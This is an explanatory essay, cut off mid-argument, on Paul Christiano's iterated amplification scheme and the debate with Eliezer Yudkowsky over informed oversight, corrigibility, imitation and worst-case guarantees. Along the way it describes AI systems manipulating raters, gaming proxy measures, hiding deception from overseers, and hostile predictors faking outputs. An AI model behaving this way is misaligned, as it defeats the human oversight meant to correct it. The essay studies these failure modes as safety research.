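# Does Iterated Amplification Solve the Alignment Problem or Move It?

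## How iterated amplification is supposed to keep an AI aligned

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems that can do more than any person can but still try to do what their users want. A human starts by working with many copies of a weak AI that the human already trusts. A new, faster AI learns to reproduce the group's answers, its copies replace the old helpers, and the cycle repeats. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed the scheme in essays and papers between 2016 and 2018. He worked at OpenAI when he and his co-authors published the main paper.

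The best-known critic of iterated amplification is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and other critics argue that it only moves the alignment problem into three subproblems: security against adversarial inputs (inputs that make a system behave badly, whether an attacker chose them or a search found them), oversight of an AI that knows things its overseer does not, and faithful training of the fast copy. They think each of these is about as hard as the problem Christiano set out to solve. In a 2018 memo that MIRI published with Christiano's replies, Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could get a powerful aligned AI this way "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real but said he had no clear sense of why they should be that hard.

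In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This narrow definition covers the AI's motives but not its knowledge or ability. In his example, an assistant who buys apples in the belief that the operator likes them is still aligned, even though the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI may also misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research, Christiano used the more specific phrase "intent alignment" for the same property.

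He also admits that the definition is very imprecise, because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. The training objective does not settle the question. Evolution optimised people for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. This gap between what a process selects for and what its product tries to do arises again later in the scheme, when the fast copy learns from the slow group.

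### Work that nobody can grade

Training a machine learning system requires a signal, such as a label, score or reward, that measures how well the system did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal comes from. A program can compute the result of a game of Go. A person can demonstrate image labeling or driving, or judge an attempt at either. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, advancing science or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these well enough to demonstrate them, or take in enough information to judge someone else's attempt.

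Developers could train on human demonstrations, but the system would learn to do the job only about as well as a person, who may do it badly. They could also wait to see the actual results, but a learning system needs a great many data points. Christiano and colleagues suppose that each new data point about the long-term health of a public transit system would arrive after a ten-year delay.

Developers usually pick something they can measure now and hope that it tracks what they want. User satisfaction, for instance, is easy to record and correlates with long-term benefit to society, up to a point. But a system that maximises satisfaction ratings hard enough may do so by keeping up false appearances or manipulating the users who give the ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Human approval has the same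 weakness when the work is too complicated to follow, because the rating then mostly reflects how good the work looks.

Christiano proposes building the missing signal out of smaller ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states the two assumptions behind this approach. A human who cannot do or judge the whole task must be able to divide any piece of it into smaller pieces, and must be able to do the smallest pieces unaided. For example, a person might split the job of defending a collection of servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two kinds of attack could interact. After many more splits, the job is reduced to tasks such as deciding whether a single line in a log file is suspicious, which a person can do.

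### Amplify, distill, repeat

Call the human H and the first AI A[0]. H trains A[0] alone, on tasks that H can demonstrate or judge. (In the 2018 paper the model begins by answering at random, so H gets nonsense back from the helpers and answers without them. The model then learns whatever H can do unaided, which comes to the same thing.)

Amplification combines a human, H, with many copies of the current AI so that the group can answer harder questions than either could alone. The group is written Amplify(H, A[n]), where A[n] is the AI after n rounds. H receives a question, thinks of helpful sub-questions, sends them to the copies and uses their replies to decide on an answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that the collaboration need not be efficient, because even if ten copies together do only 10 per cent better than one, the next model can still learn from the group.

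The group is slow and expensive, so the next step is distillation: training a single fast model to reproduce what the group does. The overseer is whoever judges the outputs of the AI in training. At the very start that is H, and afterwards it is the amplified group. One full round is then

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

and the scheme consists of applying this line over and over. H plays the same part in every round while the helpers get better.

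In an example round with invented numbers, a city asks H which of two transit designs to build. H splits the question into ten sub-questions, such as what construction will cost, how many people will ride, and how often the trains will break down. H gives each one to a copy of A[0], which answers it in a minute. H needs another ten minutes to write the sub-questions and weigh the answers, so the group takes twenty minutes if the copies work one after another. The group answers thousands of questions this way, and A[1] trains on the results. A[1] can then give roughly the group's answer to a similar question in one second.

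In the next round, H splits a harder question into ten parts and gives them to copies of A[1], which take ten seconds in all. Each of their answers stands in for ten one-minute answers from A[0], so H gets the equivalent of a hundred. In general, an answer from A[n] stands in for 10^n one-minute answers from A[0]. For A[6], that is a million minutes, or nearly two years nonstop, while H still spends ten minutes on each question. Without distillation, H would have to run every smaller group in person, and a single question at that level would take 111,111 sessions. Real gains would be smaller, because each distillation loses something and few questions split cleanly into ten.

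The group divides a question into sub-questions only to generate training data. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not work through the sub-questions as the group did, and may well find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This makes the model fast, but it also means that a correct answer from A[1] is no evidence that A[1] reached it the way the group did.

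"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tested the recursion on five toy problems, with a short hand-written program in place of H, the human who splits up questions. In one problem, the model saw a shuffle of 64 items and had to work out where an item ends up after the shuffle is repeated k times. To find where an item is after 2k shuffles, the program asked where it is after k, then where that position leads after another k. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while the ordinary method needed tens of millions of labelled examples. The results are evidence that a model can learn from its own amplified answers without its errors building up. They don't show whether people can split up real questions, as the paper acknowledges,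 or whether amplification keeps a model's motives aligned, since a model trained only on toy problems has no motives that could go wrong.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano compares iterated amplification to the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which chooses its moves with a slow search that runs a fast network many times, then trains that network to predict what the search will choose. The search corresponds to Amplify and the training to Distill. Unlike Go, where each game ends with a winner, iterated amplification has no score outside H's own judgement of how the pieces fit together.

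H makes a value judgement when deciding how much weight to put on cost as against reliability, and because there is no score, the model can learn that judgement only from H. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn the goal through the same process that makes it competent. The usual alternative is to write down a reward first and set a capable system to maximise it, which brings back the problem with proxies.

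### The argument by induction

Nothing so far shows that the end product is aligned. The argument for that has the form of a mathematical induction:

1. A[0] is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, then Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned.
3. If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned, then A[n+1] is aligned.

If all three hold, every AI in the chain is aligned, however capable it becomes.

The argument for the base case (line 1) is that A[0] is weak. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes a first system with so little time to reflect that it could do nothing dangerous without the overseer recognising it. Yudkowsky disputes even this, arguing that an AI able to imitate people well enough would already be dangerous.

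Line 2 requires more than good parts. Zhu gives the example of an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of well-meaning helpers proposes increasing views, and another, equally well-meaning, pursues views competently without knowing what they are for and ends up triple-counting them. Christiano replied to Yudkowsky on this point that misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures, so the copies must be combined in a way that adds capability without adding such pressures. Adversarial inputs are another risk. Some weirdly compelling argument might cause a copy to "go insane", in the FAQ's phrase, and a group that reads far more material than any one person is more likely to encounter such an argument.

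The other two subproblems both belong to line 3. Distillation is safe only if the overseer can tell good behaviour from bad, but A[n+1] may have information about its action that the overseer lacks. Christiano calls judging correctly in that situation informed oversight. Even if the overseer judges every answer perfectly, training fits the model only to the questions that came up in training. A model that matches the group on all of those may be optimizing for something else, which would show up on other questions. In *Iterated Amplification*, his collected essays on the scheme, Christiano counts the unfinished parts among the most important open questions in AI alignment.

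The main safeguard is that the overseer should always be more capable than the system it is training. Zhu describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. Amplification produces a group much more capable than A[n], and distillation produces a model that is better than A[n] but less capable than the group. The group should therefore be able to see through any plan the new model makes. Because thorough inspection takes a lot of work, the group inspects only a random sample of the model's actions, demands an explanation of each in as much detail as it likes, and penalises any subversion it finds very heavily. The FAQ compares this to tax audits, where rare checks deter people if the punishment is severe enough.

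How much stronger the group is than the model matters a lot, and the accounts differ. Christiano and colleagues call the group "modestly smarter" than a single copy, while the FAQ describes the new model as "much weaker" than the group that trains it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analyses a version that trains a model to imitate the group and has the group check it each time the training target changes. In this version, the overseer is guaranteed to be at least as strong as whatever the model learned to imitate. But the model itself may end up stronger if it finds a compact way of doing what the group does, and Hubinger thinks it must find one for the training to be affordable. Even a stronger overseer could miss a deception if hiding one is easier than finding it.

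The overseer's strength also comes from copies of A[n], so one bad round spoils the check on the next. Suppose each round has an independent 99 per cent chance of preserving alignment. The chance that a hundred rounds all preserve it is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The induction works only if each step is very nearly certain or the errors shrink from one round to the next.

Christiano's plan relies on errors shrinking along the chain. According to the FAQ, the property he wants to pass down is something close to corrigibility, which means being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. When a corrigible AI is unsure what its overseer would approve of, it asks, and the helpers it asks can pass the question up to H. Christiano suspects that corrigibility has a simple core that an AI can learn without mastering all of human values. He also suspects that a somewhat corrigible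 AI will want to become more so, much as a very cautious person wants to hear about other ways they could go wrong. He had no proof of either claim, and according to the FAQ he would be far more pessimistic about the agenda if corrigibility proved hard to learn safely or easy to lose.

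## Which problems its author said were unsolved

Christiano named most of the weak points in iterated amplification himself, in posts he began publishing in March 2016, two years before Yudkowsky's memo. In 2016 he worried most about informed oversight, but by early 2018 he worried more about whether any training method can produce a model that never behaves catastrophically.

### Oversight and security, 2016

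Christiano's March 2016 post is about informed oversight, which he thought most likely to contain the real difficulty. He listed four other missing parts, all of them already established topics in machine learning: robust prediction (models that keep working on inputs unlike their training data), active learning (letting the model choose which examples to ask about), semi-supervised learning (learning mostly from unlabelled examples) and algorithm learning (training models to carry out step-by-step procedures).

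Christiano also acknowledged that informed oversight might be exactly as hard as value alignment, the original problem of building an AI that acts on its users' values. If so, iterated amplification would have replaced one problem with another that is equally hard. Yudkowsky later made a similar complaint, but he believed it was true, while Christiano said only that he couldn't rule it out.

In another early post, on turning a person's preferences into a reward signal, Christiano considered six difficulties relatively straightforward, such as rewards that come rarely or take a long time to work out. He had no workable approach to three others: informed oversight, producing better long-term reasoning than a human's (the job of amplification), and stopping a powerful agent from exploiting flaws in its reward. He wasn't sure that informed oversight had a general solution, because there may be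 "some inherent limitations on delegation".

Christiano also worried about H, because a trick, a threat or a strange argument can make a sensible person behave badly, and a model that learns to imitate that person inherits the same weaknesses. In a post published before February 2017, he proposed security amplification, which means making bad inputs harder to find in each round than in the last. He hoped to do this by meta-execution, a way of dividing work so that no copy sees the whole input or the whole chain of reasoning.

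Christiano admitted in the same post that the biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution, the one concrete method he had offered, could work at all. Even if it did, it would be hard to tell whether it made the system more secure. Security amplification probably also needs a starting system that is already fairly secure, and it removes only the weak spots that came from the human, not those introduced by training. He later added a note to the post saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that it was "now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work".

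He also added notes to the March 2016 post saying that he no longer thought informed oversight was the most serious missing part, and that it was now unclear whether robust learning was possible.

### Three areas of work, 2017

In February 2017 Christiano published an overview of the research he thought alignment needed. He grouped it into three areas and said roughly how close each was to a solution.

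One area was reliability and robustness, which means getting models to behave acceptably on rare inputs and on inputs unlike their training data. He wrote that researchers understood this problem well and recognised that it mattered, but that it looked "really hard" and most of them were improving average performance instead. Another area was oversight and reward learning, which means training a system on a complicated objective learned from people. He thought existing approaches here were much closer to working, but still too expensive, too easy to exploit, and likely to fail as models became more powerful.

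The remaining area was deliberation and amplification, which means producing judgements better than any human's. Amplification is the step that gives Christiano's scheme its name, but in 2017 this was the area he knew least about. He said it was completely unclear how hard it was or how far away a solution might be, and that few people were studying it.

Christiano required every method in this work to be secure, competitive and scalable. A secure method works even if nature behaves like an adversary, a competitive one produces an aligned AI that costs hardly more than an unaligned one, and a scalable one keeps working as the underlying models become more powerful. He conceded that these requirements might be impossible to meet. If so, he wanted researchers to work out exactly why, so that they could choose more modest goals and prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution.

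Christiano applied this standard when he called a subproblem unsolved, meaning that nobody had a method they could expect to work even under the worst conditions. A developer content with a method that usually works might have described the same research more optimistically.

### Worst-case behaviour, February 2018

Christiano returned to robustness in a post of 1 February 2018. A powerful system that does well on average might still fail on a rare input, and one failure could cause irreversible damage. He therefore wanted a worst-case guarantee, an assurance that a system never behaves catastrophically on any input. He used "prosaic AI alignment" to mean aligning AI built with roughly the kinds of machine learning that already exist. He thought the difficulty of getting a worst-case guarantee was among the most likely reasons this might be impossible, though it would also take some bad luck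 in how machine learning turns out to behave. If nobody could solve the problem, he wrote, this would call into question whether aligned machine learning was feasible at all, which would affect other approaches to alignment as well as his own.

Christiano made the goal easier by concentrating on malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence against its users. Benign failures, which are mistakes, would be tolerable. But it isn't always clear which kind a failure is. Suppose a system guesses a person's preferences slightly wrong and searches through every strategy for the one that best satisfies its guess. The mistake was benign, but the system is now using all its intelligence to pursue something the person doesn't want. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigibility would separate the two kinds of failure more sharply, but he called this hope "highly speculative".

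He described three techniques that might lead to a worst-case guarantee:

- Adversarial training uses a second model to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe, and then trains the first model on what it finds.
- Verification tries to prove that no such input exists.
- Transparency means looking inside the model to find out how it produces its behaviour.

All three seemed very difficult to Christiano, but he knew of no convincing reason they must fail, and he thought they might succeed in combination. He also said he didn't work in any of these areas. He had dropped another technique from earlier versions of the list because he had become too pessimistic about it. That technique amounted to training a great many models at once in a compressed form, so that developers could compare their answers.

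### The prize for finding a fatal flaw, March 2018

In March 2018 Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach was doomed. He announced the contest in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a LessWrong post, and accepted entries until 20 April, including work already published. He warned that the contest wasn't meant to be fair, since he had not explained his ideas clearly and they could be completely wrong yet hard to refute.

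He gave six examples of obstacles that he thought might "totally kill" the approach:

1. Some parts of human thinking may be too big for a model to learn safely from a person, and may also be impossible to divide safely into smaller parts. Security amplification might be impossible for a related reason.
2. A closer look at what amplification has to do may show that it doesn't get around the fundamental problems that MIRI studies. It might work only if researchers first gained a much deeper understanding of how effective thinking works.
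3. Amplification may magnify some kinds of error, or of malign optimisation, in ways that nobody can easily control.
4. Corrigibility may be an incoherent idea. It may also be too hard to learn, may not protect against prediction errors as well as he was counting on, or may not survive amplification.
5. It may be impossible to guarantee a safety property such as corrigibility in the worst case.
6. Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well. He thought this was most likely when the overseer has to determine which behaviour is catastrophic.

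Most of this list concerns amplification and the last two items concern distillation, so Christiano had doubts about both steps the induction argument needs. Item 2 is nearly the same as the critics' main charge. Christiano didn't think the charge was true, but thought it likely enough to be worth paying someone to show it.

A commenter on the post pointed out that alignment depends on what a system does in extreme situations, which are hard to test, so even the first round might fail to preserve it. Christiano replied that his main concern was keeping the system corrigible in such situations. For that, corrigibility has to be a coherent concept that is easy enough to learn. He thought it probably was, but was far from certain. The worst-case techniques also have to prevent catastrophic failures on unfamiliar inputs. He suspected they could, but was even less confident about this.

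Another commenter asked what a convincing argument against the scheme would look like. Christiano answered with examples of arguments that had already changed his mind, none of which, he said, used heavy machinery. One was an earlier comment by the same person, which had, in his words, "forced me to lower my overall goals" for security amplification, although he believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form. A post by the researcher Jessica Taylor had made him more sceptical about building a safe general-purpose predictor directly. Her work and discussions with people at MIRI had also made him pessimistic about training many models in compressed form, the technique he had dropped in February.

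Christiano divided the $10,000 among three entries:

- Wei Dai received $5,000 for a post, and the discussion around it, on how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces.
- A commenter with the username eric_langlois received $3,000 for an argument that security amplification is probably harder than it seems.
- A contributor called William_S received $2,000 for a clear explanation of a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme. Christiano counted this entry as clarification, because the point wasn't new.

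The two larger awards went to objections about dividing work and knowledge into small pieces, which amplification depends on. Neither award was for showing that informed oversight or worst-case guarantees are impossible. Christiano said the contest had clarified his thinking and shown him where he needed to explain his research better. He kept developing the scheme, so he evidently didn't consider any of the winning arguments fatal.

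The table below lists what he had conceded about each subproblem by the end of 2018.

| Subproblem | Where he first stated it | How serious he called it | How he later revised that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed oversight | Post on informed oversight, March 2016 | The likeliest place for the real difficulty to hide, and possibly as hard as value alignment | No longer the most serious, according to a later note, but still a possible fatal obstacle in March 2018 |
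| Robustness and worst-case behaviour | Same post, as "robust prediction" | "Really hard" (February 2017) | Among the likeliest reasons that prosaic alignment might be impossible (February 2018) |
| Amplification | Posts before February 2017 | No workable approach yet, and completely unclear how hard | May magnify errors, or may fail to get around the original problem (March 2018) |
| Security amplification | Post on the subject, before February 2017 | Unclear whether meta-execution could work at all | Meta-execution can't work on its own, and he lowered his goals |
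| Corrigibility as a safeguard | Post on worst-case performance, February 2018 | "Highly speculative" as a way to separate malign from benign failures | Probably coherent and learnable, but far from certain (March 2018) |

### What would have made him give up

Christiano also told Yudkowsky in 2018 that he would be "largely convinced" he was doomed if someone persuaded him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. Reliability here means training a system that can be trusted never to fail catastrophically. He considered both problems hard but didn't yet see a reason to be "super pessimistic" about either.

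Christiano accepted that if the group in amplification could become more capable only by carrying out unaligned optimisation, he would still face the original alignment problem. He thought his disagreement with Yudkowsky on this point came down to how far people can divide up mental work. He hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results, and then running the tests.

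A third condition concerned cost. Let C be the cost of an unaligned AI, and let f(C) be the extra cost of making an equally capable aligned one. Christiano explained in the comments on the prize that he wanted f(C)/C to fall towards zero as AI systems became more complex. For example, if f(C) is the square root of C, an AI that costs 10,000 units needs 100 more for alignment, an increase of 1 per cent, while an AI that costs 100 million needs 10,000 more, an increase of 0.01 per cent.

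If the extra cost, f(C), were always ten times C, the aligned AI would cost eleven times as much at every size. Christiano said that a constant overhead like this would make him pessimistic, and that demonstrating it would qualify for the prize, but that it wouldn't necessarily doom the scheme. He was harsher in his replies to Yudkowsky, calling even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". He would consider the scheme doomed if f(C) grew faster than C. If f(C) were C to the power 1.5, for example, the extra cost would be 100 times the original cost for the smaller AI and 10,000 times for the larger one. The extra cost matters because developers who don't care about alignment can build the cheaper system.

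Entrants could also win by showing that the scheme "tops out", meaning it stops working beyond some level of capability. Christiano thought a significant part of its value came from cases where it would help only for a while, but proof that it tops out would still make him "way more pessimistic".

To meet any of these conditions, a critic had to do more than refute one proposed solution. Christiano wanted arguments that raise a problem, consider the plausible responses, and show that the natural fixes systematically fail. He didn't need a formal proof and doubted that one would be convincing by itself, since people could always dispute how it defined the problem. He also accepted arguments that relied on strange situations or unlikely adversaries, because he was looking for a method that works even under extremely pessimistic assumptions.

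He also limited the scheme's goal to producing aligned equivalents of particular techniques, such as reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards. He hoped the scheme would scale indefinitely for a fixed AI design, but he expected each new technique for building AI to bring its own alignment problem. People could therefore solve his version and still "easily die", as he put it, if their aligned AI failed to solve the next one.

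One commenter thought these limits implied an unstated concession, that iterated amplification could be aligned or perform as well as the best systems, but not both. The commenter argued that human translators have skills that they can't explain or divide into small steps. A scheme that divides translation finely enough to be safe would lose those skills, while one that keeps the task whole could pick up bad behaviour from the people it learns from. Christiano replied that learning from an untrustworthy source is a separate problem, which would arise even without AI. He considered a problem out of scope if it would still occur with a secure human in the AI's place. But he granted that his definition of alignment did cover this case and said that he should state the problem more carefully.

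When Christiano began publishing his collected essays on the scheme in October 2018, he described it in the preface as a research programme in a preliminary state, though he thought it was the most concrete framework available for aligning powerful machine learning systems. After March 2021, answering the forum question *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, he wrote that models trained this way probably do have capability limits. He added that he had discussed some of the underlying issues before 2018, but that it hadn't been clear then whether they would require a fundamental change to the method or only adjustments.

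## The case that the difficulty has only been moved

Yudkowsky wrote *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in March 2018, the month of Christiano's prize offer. He warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme. His overall complaint was that Christiano had left many details open and could answer each objection by settling one of them, but in a way that made some other objection worse. Yudkowsky could find no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables where this whole scheme works".

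Four of the open details show the pattern:

| Open detail | Choice that answers one objection | Objection that this choice makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| How long each copy works | Months or years, so that a group can do serious research | Training needs a great many examples, and nobody can collect enough if each one takes a person a month |
| How capable each copy is | As capable as Christiano himself | Copying such a person takes a more powerful and more dangerous learner |
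| How exact the copying is | Near perfect, so that a copy of a good person is also good | Near-perfect copying is very expensive and again takes a very powerful learner |
| How developers weed out untrustworthy learners | Train a million of them and compare their answers | The scheme costs a million times as much as an unaligned system |

As Yudkowsky understood him, Christiano wanted copies that work for a single day and are less capable than the average person. Yudkowsky doubted that a group of these copies would ever invent fire or the wheel.

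Any unfinished proposal has open details, so the complaint matters only if the choices conflict. Yudkowsky gave three main arguments that they do.

### Aligned parts, unaligned whole

Yudkowsky had asked Christiano what the amplified group would look like before distillation turned it into a single model. Christiano described people who live for one day and consult each other by phone number, with nobody seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written instructions for handling Chinese symbols, giving the people outside sensible replies in Chinese. Searle argued that because the person doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either.

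Yudkowsky thinks that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even if the person inside doesn't. But then the person has no say in what the room writes. If the room orders dinner, the order won't reflect that person's taste in food. His argument about alignment has the same form:

1. An agent's good intentions affect only what the agent understands.
2. When the group does something far beyond any single copy, no copy understands what the group is doing.
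3. The copies' good intentions therefore don't control what the group does.

So showing that every copy is aligned isn't enough. Some further assumption has to connect the copies' alignment to the group's, and Yudkowsky didn't know which one Christiano had in mind. He also doubted that letting the copies use their own judgement would help. Good people running a computer by hand could refuse to write a symbol, but they wouldn't know which symbols served a bad purpose.

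Premise 2 needs the most support, and Yudkowsky defended it with the example of Hessian-free optimization, a machine learning method. Training a neural network means adjusting its numbers to reduce its errors, which is like walking downhill in fog. The slope shows which way is down, and the curvature shows how quickly the slope changes, so a method that uses both can take better steps. But for a network with a million adjustable numbers, the full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimization uses the information in the table without writing it out.

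Yudkowsky asked how a group of copies could invent Hessian-free optimization if each had one day, began it knowing only arithmetic, and was bright enough to learn algebra by the end. People can picture curvature by thinking of acceleration, but he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain the method well enough for someone to design with it. Even if one existed, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. If the group did invent the method, he thought, its members would be carrying out steps they didn't understand, like a dog trained to operate a computer.

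A large enough group might also make progress by trial and error, keeping whatever its members approve of. Yudkowsky expected that a search like this, once it became much smarter than the members, would find ways to manipulate them into approving.

Christiano replied that he was relying on his view that misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, rather than inferring the group's alignment from that of its members. These pressures are processes that push a system towards something its users don't want. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process and never to add one.

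In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one reader objected that there is always pressure to be unaligned, since even people who work for others have interests of their own. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove this pressure and hadn't claimed to have done so. He listed three sources of pressure he was struggling with: people optimizing in order to compete, ideas that spread through the group because they are good at spreading, and people who sometimes start to pursue harmful ends. His reply supplied the extra assumption Yudkowsky had asked for, but nobody had shown that it was true, so the composition argument still applied to the scheme as it stood.

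The argument is stronger the more finely the scheme divides the work. Another commenter worried that a group could work out how to upload a human mind to a computer, which might take a competent scientist a year of reasoning, only if its members became "human transistors", each doing a tiny step in a computation that nobody understood. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who each thought for a week, one after another, could really not match one scientist who thought for a year. The commenter accepted that they plausibly could, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, although their thinking time would add up to about 190 years. A scientist can learn what the others have found and add something to it in a week, but nobody can do that in ten minutes.

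Christiano's answer was to divide the knowledge as well as the work, so that different people keep track of different constraints on a theory. Some work, such as a sudden creative insight, might be impossible to divide, and a brute-force search would have to replace it. He thought this would be acceptable if the group could still divide the job of checking whether a proposed solution was dangerous.

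One commenter questioned iterated amplification using the example of tree search, a game-playing method in which many small processes each examine one branch of possible moves. As long as each process does its job faithfully, its own alignment is irrelevant, and what matters is whether tree search was the right method and whether it scores positions well. The commenter concluded that iterated amplification was "just passing the alignment buck" to the choice of how to combine small computations, a problem that seemed just as hard as the original.

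Ordinary organisations are some evidence against the strongest version of the argument. As another reader noted, companies get results that no employee could achieve alone, and they are usually only moderately unaligned, because their executives understand the whole company fairly well. The comparison supports Christiano's view only if someone in the amplified group has a similar overview of its work.

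Christiano also thought people could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as transistors, and he was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, a reader asked whether they had appeared, and he answered, "I think not". He was happy with the progress on easier questions of the same kind but said it was much slower than he had hoped.

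### A copier that must already be trustworthy

Yudkowsky's second argument is about distillation, and in particular about the AI that learns to copy people. He believes that an AI able to copy a person closely must itself be very powerful. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The scheme needs a powerful AI that copies people, and later groups, faithfully.
2. If developers can trust a powerful AI to do this, they already know how to get a powerful AI to do what they want. They could use that method to build an aligned AI directly.
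3. If they can't trust it, then they can't trust the copies it makes, and amplification has nothing safe to work with.
4. Iterated amplification is therefore either unnecessary or impossible to start.

This is the argument behind his conclusion that the scheme works only for people who already have an aligned superintelligence.

Christiano once suggested a way to get reliable copies of people out of untrustworthy AIs. Developers would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one would aim only to predict people accurately. Where the predictors disagreed, developers would check them against what a real person did and throw out any that were wrong.

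Yudkowsky tried to estimate how many checks this would take. Suppose the group sends a quadrillion messages to produce an answer, and an attacker could corrupt the answer by faking a billion of them. A hostile predictor would then need to fake each message with a probability of only one in a million. Each comparison with a real person would raise the odds against it by only about one part in a million, so a million checks would raise them by a factor of about 2.7, and seven million would raise them to roughly 1,000 to 1. But with a million predictors, some hostile ones would survive by luck. Yudkowsky therefore doubled the number of checks to 14 million, which brings the odds to about a million to one. Each check requires a person to think for a day, so 14 million would take more than 38,000 years of human work. He suspected that developers might need 14 million checks for every bad predictor.

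Christiano's best guess was that a small, fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough, given some plausible assumptions. But he had already become pessimistic about this method, partly because he thought a million predictors would be too few. He also agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable. By then he was relying on informed oversight and the worst-case techniques in his February post, with a smarter AI, which would come from amplification, overseeing the one in training. Premise 2 therefore fails if the copier can be made trustworthy only with an overseer produced by amplification, because developers couldn't use that method without amplification.

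### How bad a copy can be

Yudkowsky considered imitation the most interesting part of Christiano's idea. A system that learns by trial and error to win a person's approval may do so in ways the person would hate. An exact copy of a good person wouldn't have this problem, because it would share that person's motives. Yudkowsky said he would trust Christiano, or the researcher Carl Shulman, with "the keys to the universe", and thought a civilisation of Christianos could do some good things. He agreed that exact imitation would avoid several standard machine learning failures, including what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem, in which a system does what its training measured and also something harmful that nobody measured.

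But nobody expects to make exact copies, Christiano included. Yudkowsky's third argument is about what happens when the copies are inexact:

1. Any practical copy of a person will differ from the person in some way.
2. Whether the copy is safe depends on what kind of difference it is.
3. A copy can look very similar to the person and still differ in a dangerous way.
4. Developers who know only that a copy looks similar therefore have no guarantee that it is safe.

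He gave examples of how much the kind of difference between a copy and the person matters. If a copy were exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, and developers knew this for certain, he would consider it fairly safe. If training guaranteed only that the copy's outputs were numerically close to the person's, he expected a clever adversary to find a harmful output within the permitted error very quickly. If training guaranteed only that people couldn't tell the copy from a human, it would not protect against harms people can't detect.

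He then used the letter D for the amount of imperfection that a version of the scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much imperfection. A DD-imitation is a copy, with the same imperfection, of a group of D-imitations, so it contains errors from both rounds. He would take a practical interest in the scheme if he believed all of the following:

1. Developers can build AIs that are able to learn D-imitations and DD-imitations before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
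2. The copies reliably keep the goodness of the people they imitate, despite the imperfections.
3. A group of D-imitations is capable enough for a "pivotal act", his term for an action big enough to end the danger from other AI projects. The members' alignment also has to govern what the group does, and this has to survive another round of copying.
4. Developers can either trust one very powerful AI to copy faithfully or get reliable copies from many untrustworthy AIs. The latter has to work with a realistic number of trusted people and examples, and at a cost closer to 20 times than a million times that of an unaligned system.

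Condition 3 repeats the composition argument, and condition 4 repeats the argument about the copier. Condition 2 is new, and it has to hold in every round. Yudkowsky allows a larger slowdown than Christiano, who thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on exact imitation, so his scheme lacks the property that most impressed Yudkowsky. He wanted copies that "mess up all over the place" but never use their intelligence towards a harmful end, so they could be much less capable without being less aligned. He admitted that this required good solutions to informed oversight and reliability.

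Much depends on how many kinds of error a copy can have and still be corrigible. One commenter had discussed a thought experiment with Christiano in which aliens train humans to be their assistants, and the humans try hard to help without causing a catastrophe but know little about alien life. As the commenter remembered it, Christiano thought some reasonable training could make this work. The commenter doubted it at first, since the humans would have to learn a vast amount about alien life, but later found it more plausible because there aren't many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most of them are easy to recognise. If corrigibility tolerates a wide range of errors, a D-imitation could be flawed and still safe, but otherwise each distillation could destroy corrigibility.

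Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his Alignment Newsletter, was most worried about whether groups of copies could become highly capable and whether inexact imitation would bring back the usual problems. He had a weak intuition that many important tasks can't be divided, but he was optimistic that experiments could settle this. He was also somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers became good at seeing inside models.

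Despite his objections to Christiano's work, Yudkowsky thought that any idea that really attacked one of the difficulties of alignment was an unusual accomplishment, even if it raised others. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

### A proof that wouldn't need the scheme

Eric Langlois, one of the prize winners, also argued in the thread of *Prize for probable problems* that the scheme is redundant. He thought iterated amplification could give a modest gain in capability for a small loss of alignment, but he expected the loss to grow with the gain. Here is the argument behind this:

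1. It is easy and tempting for H to use the copies to run a search, by asking what an action would lead to, asking how good that outcome would be, and then trying another action. If H misjudges even some outcomes, the search can settle on one of them.
2. H therefore needs rules for using the copies safely.
3. Writing those rules is as hard as writing rules for any other computer system, including an ordinary one with a processor and memory.
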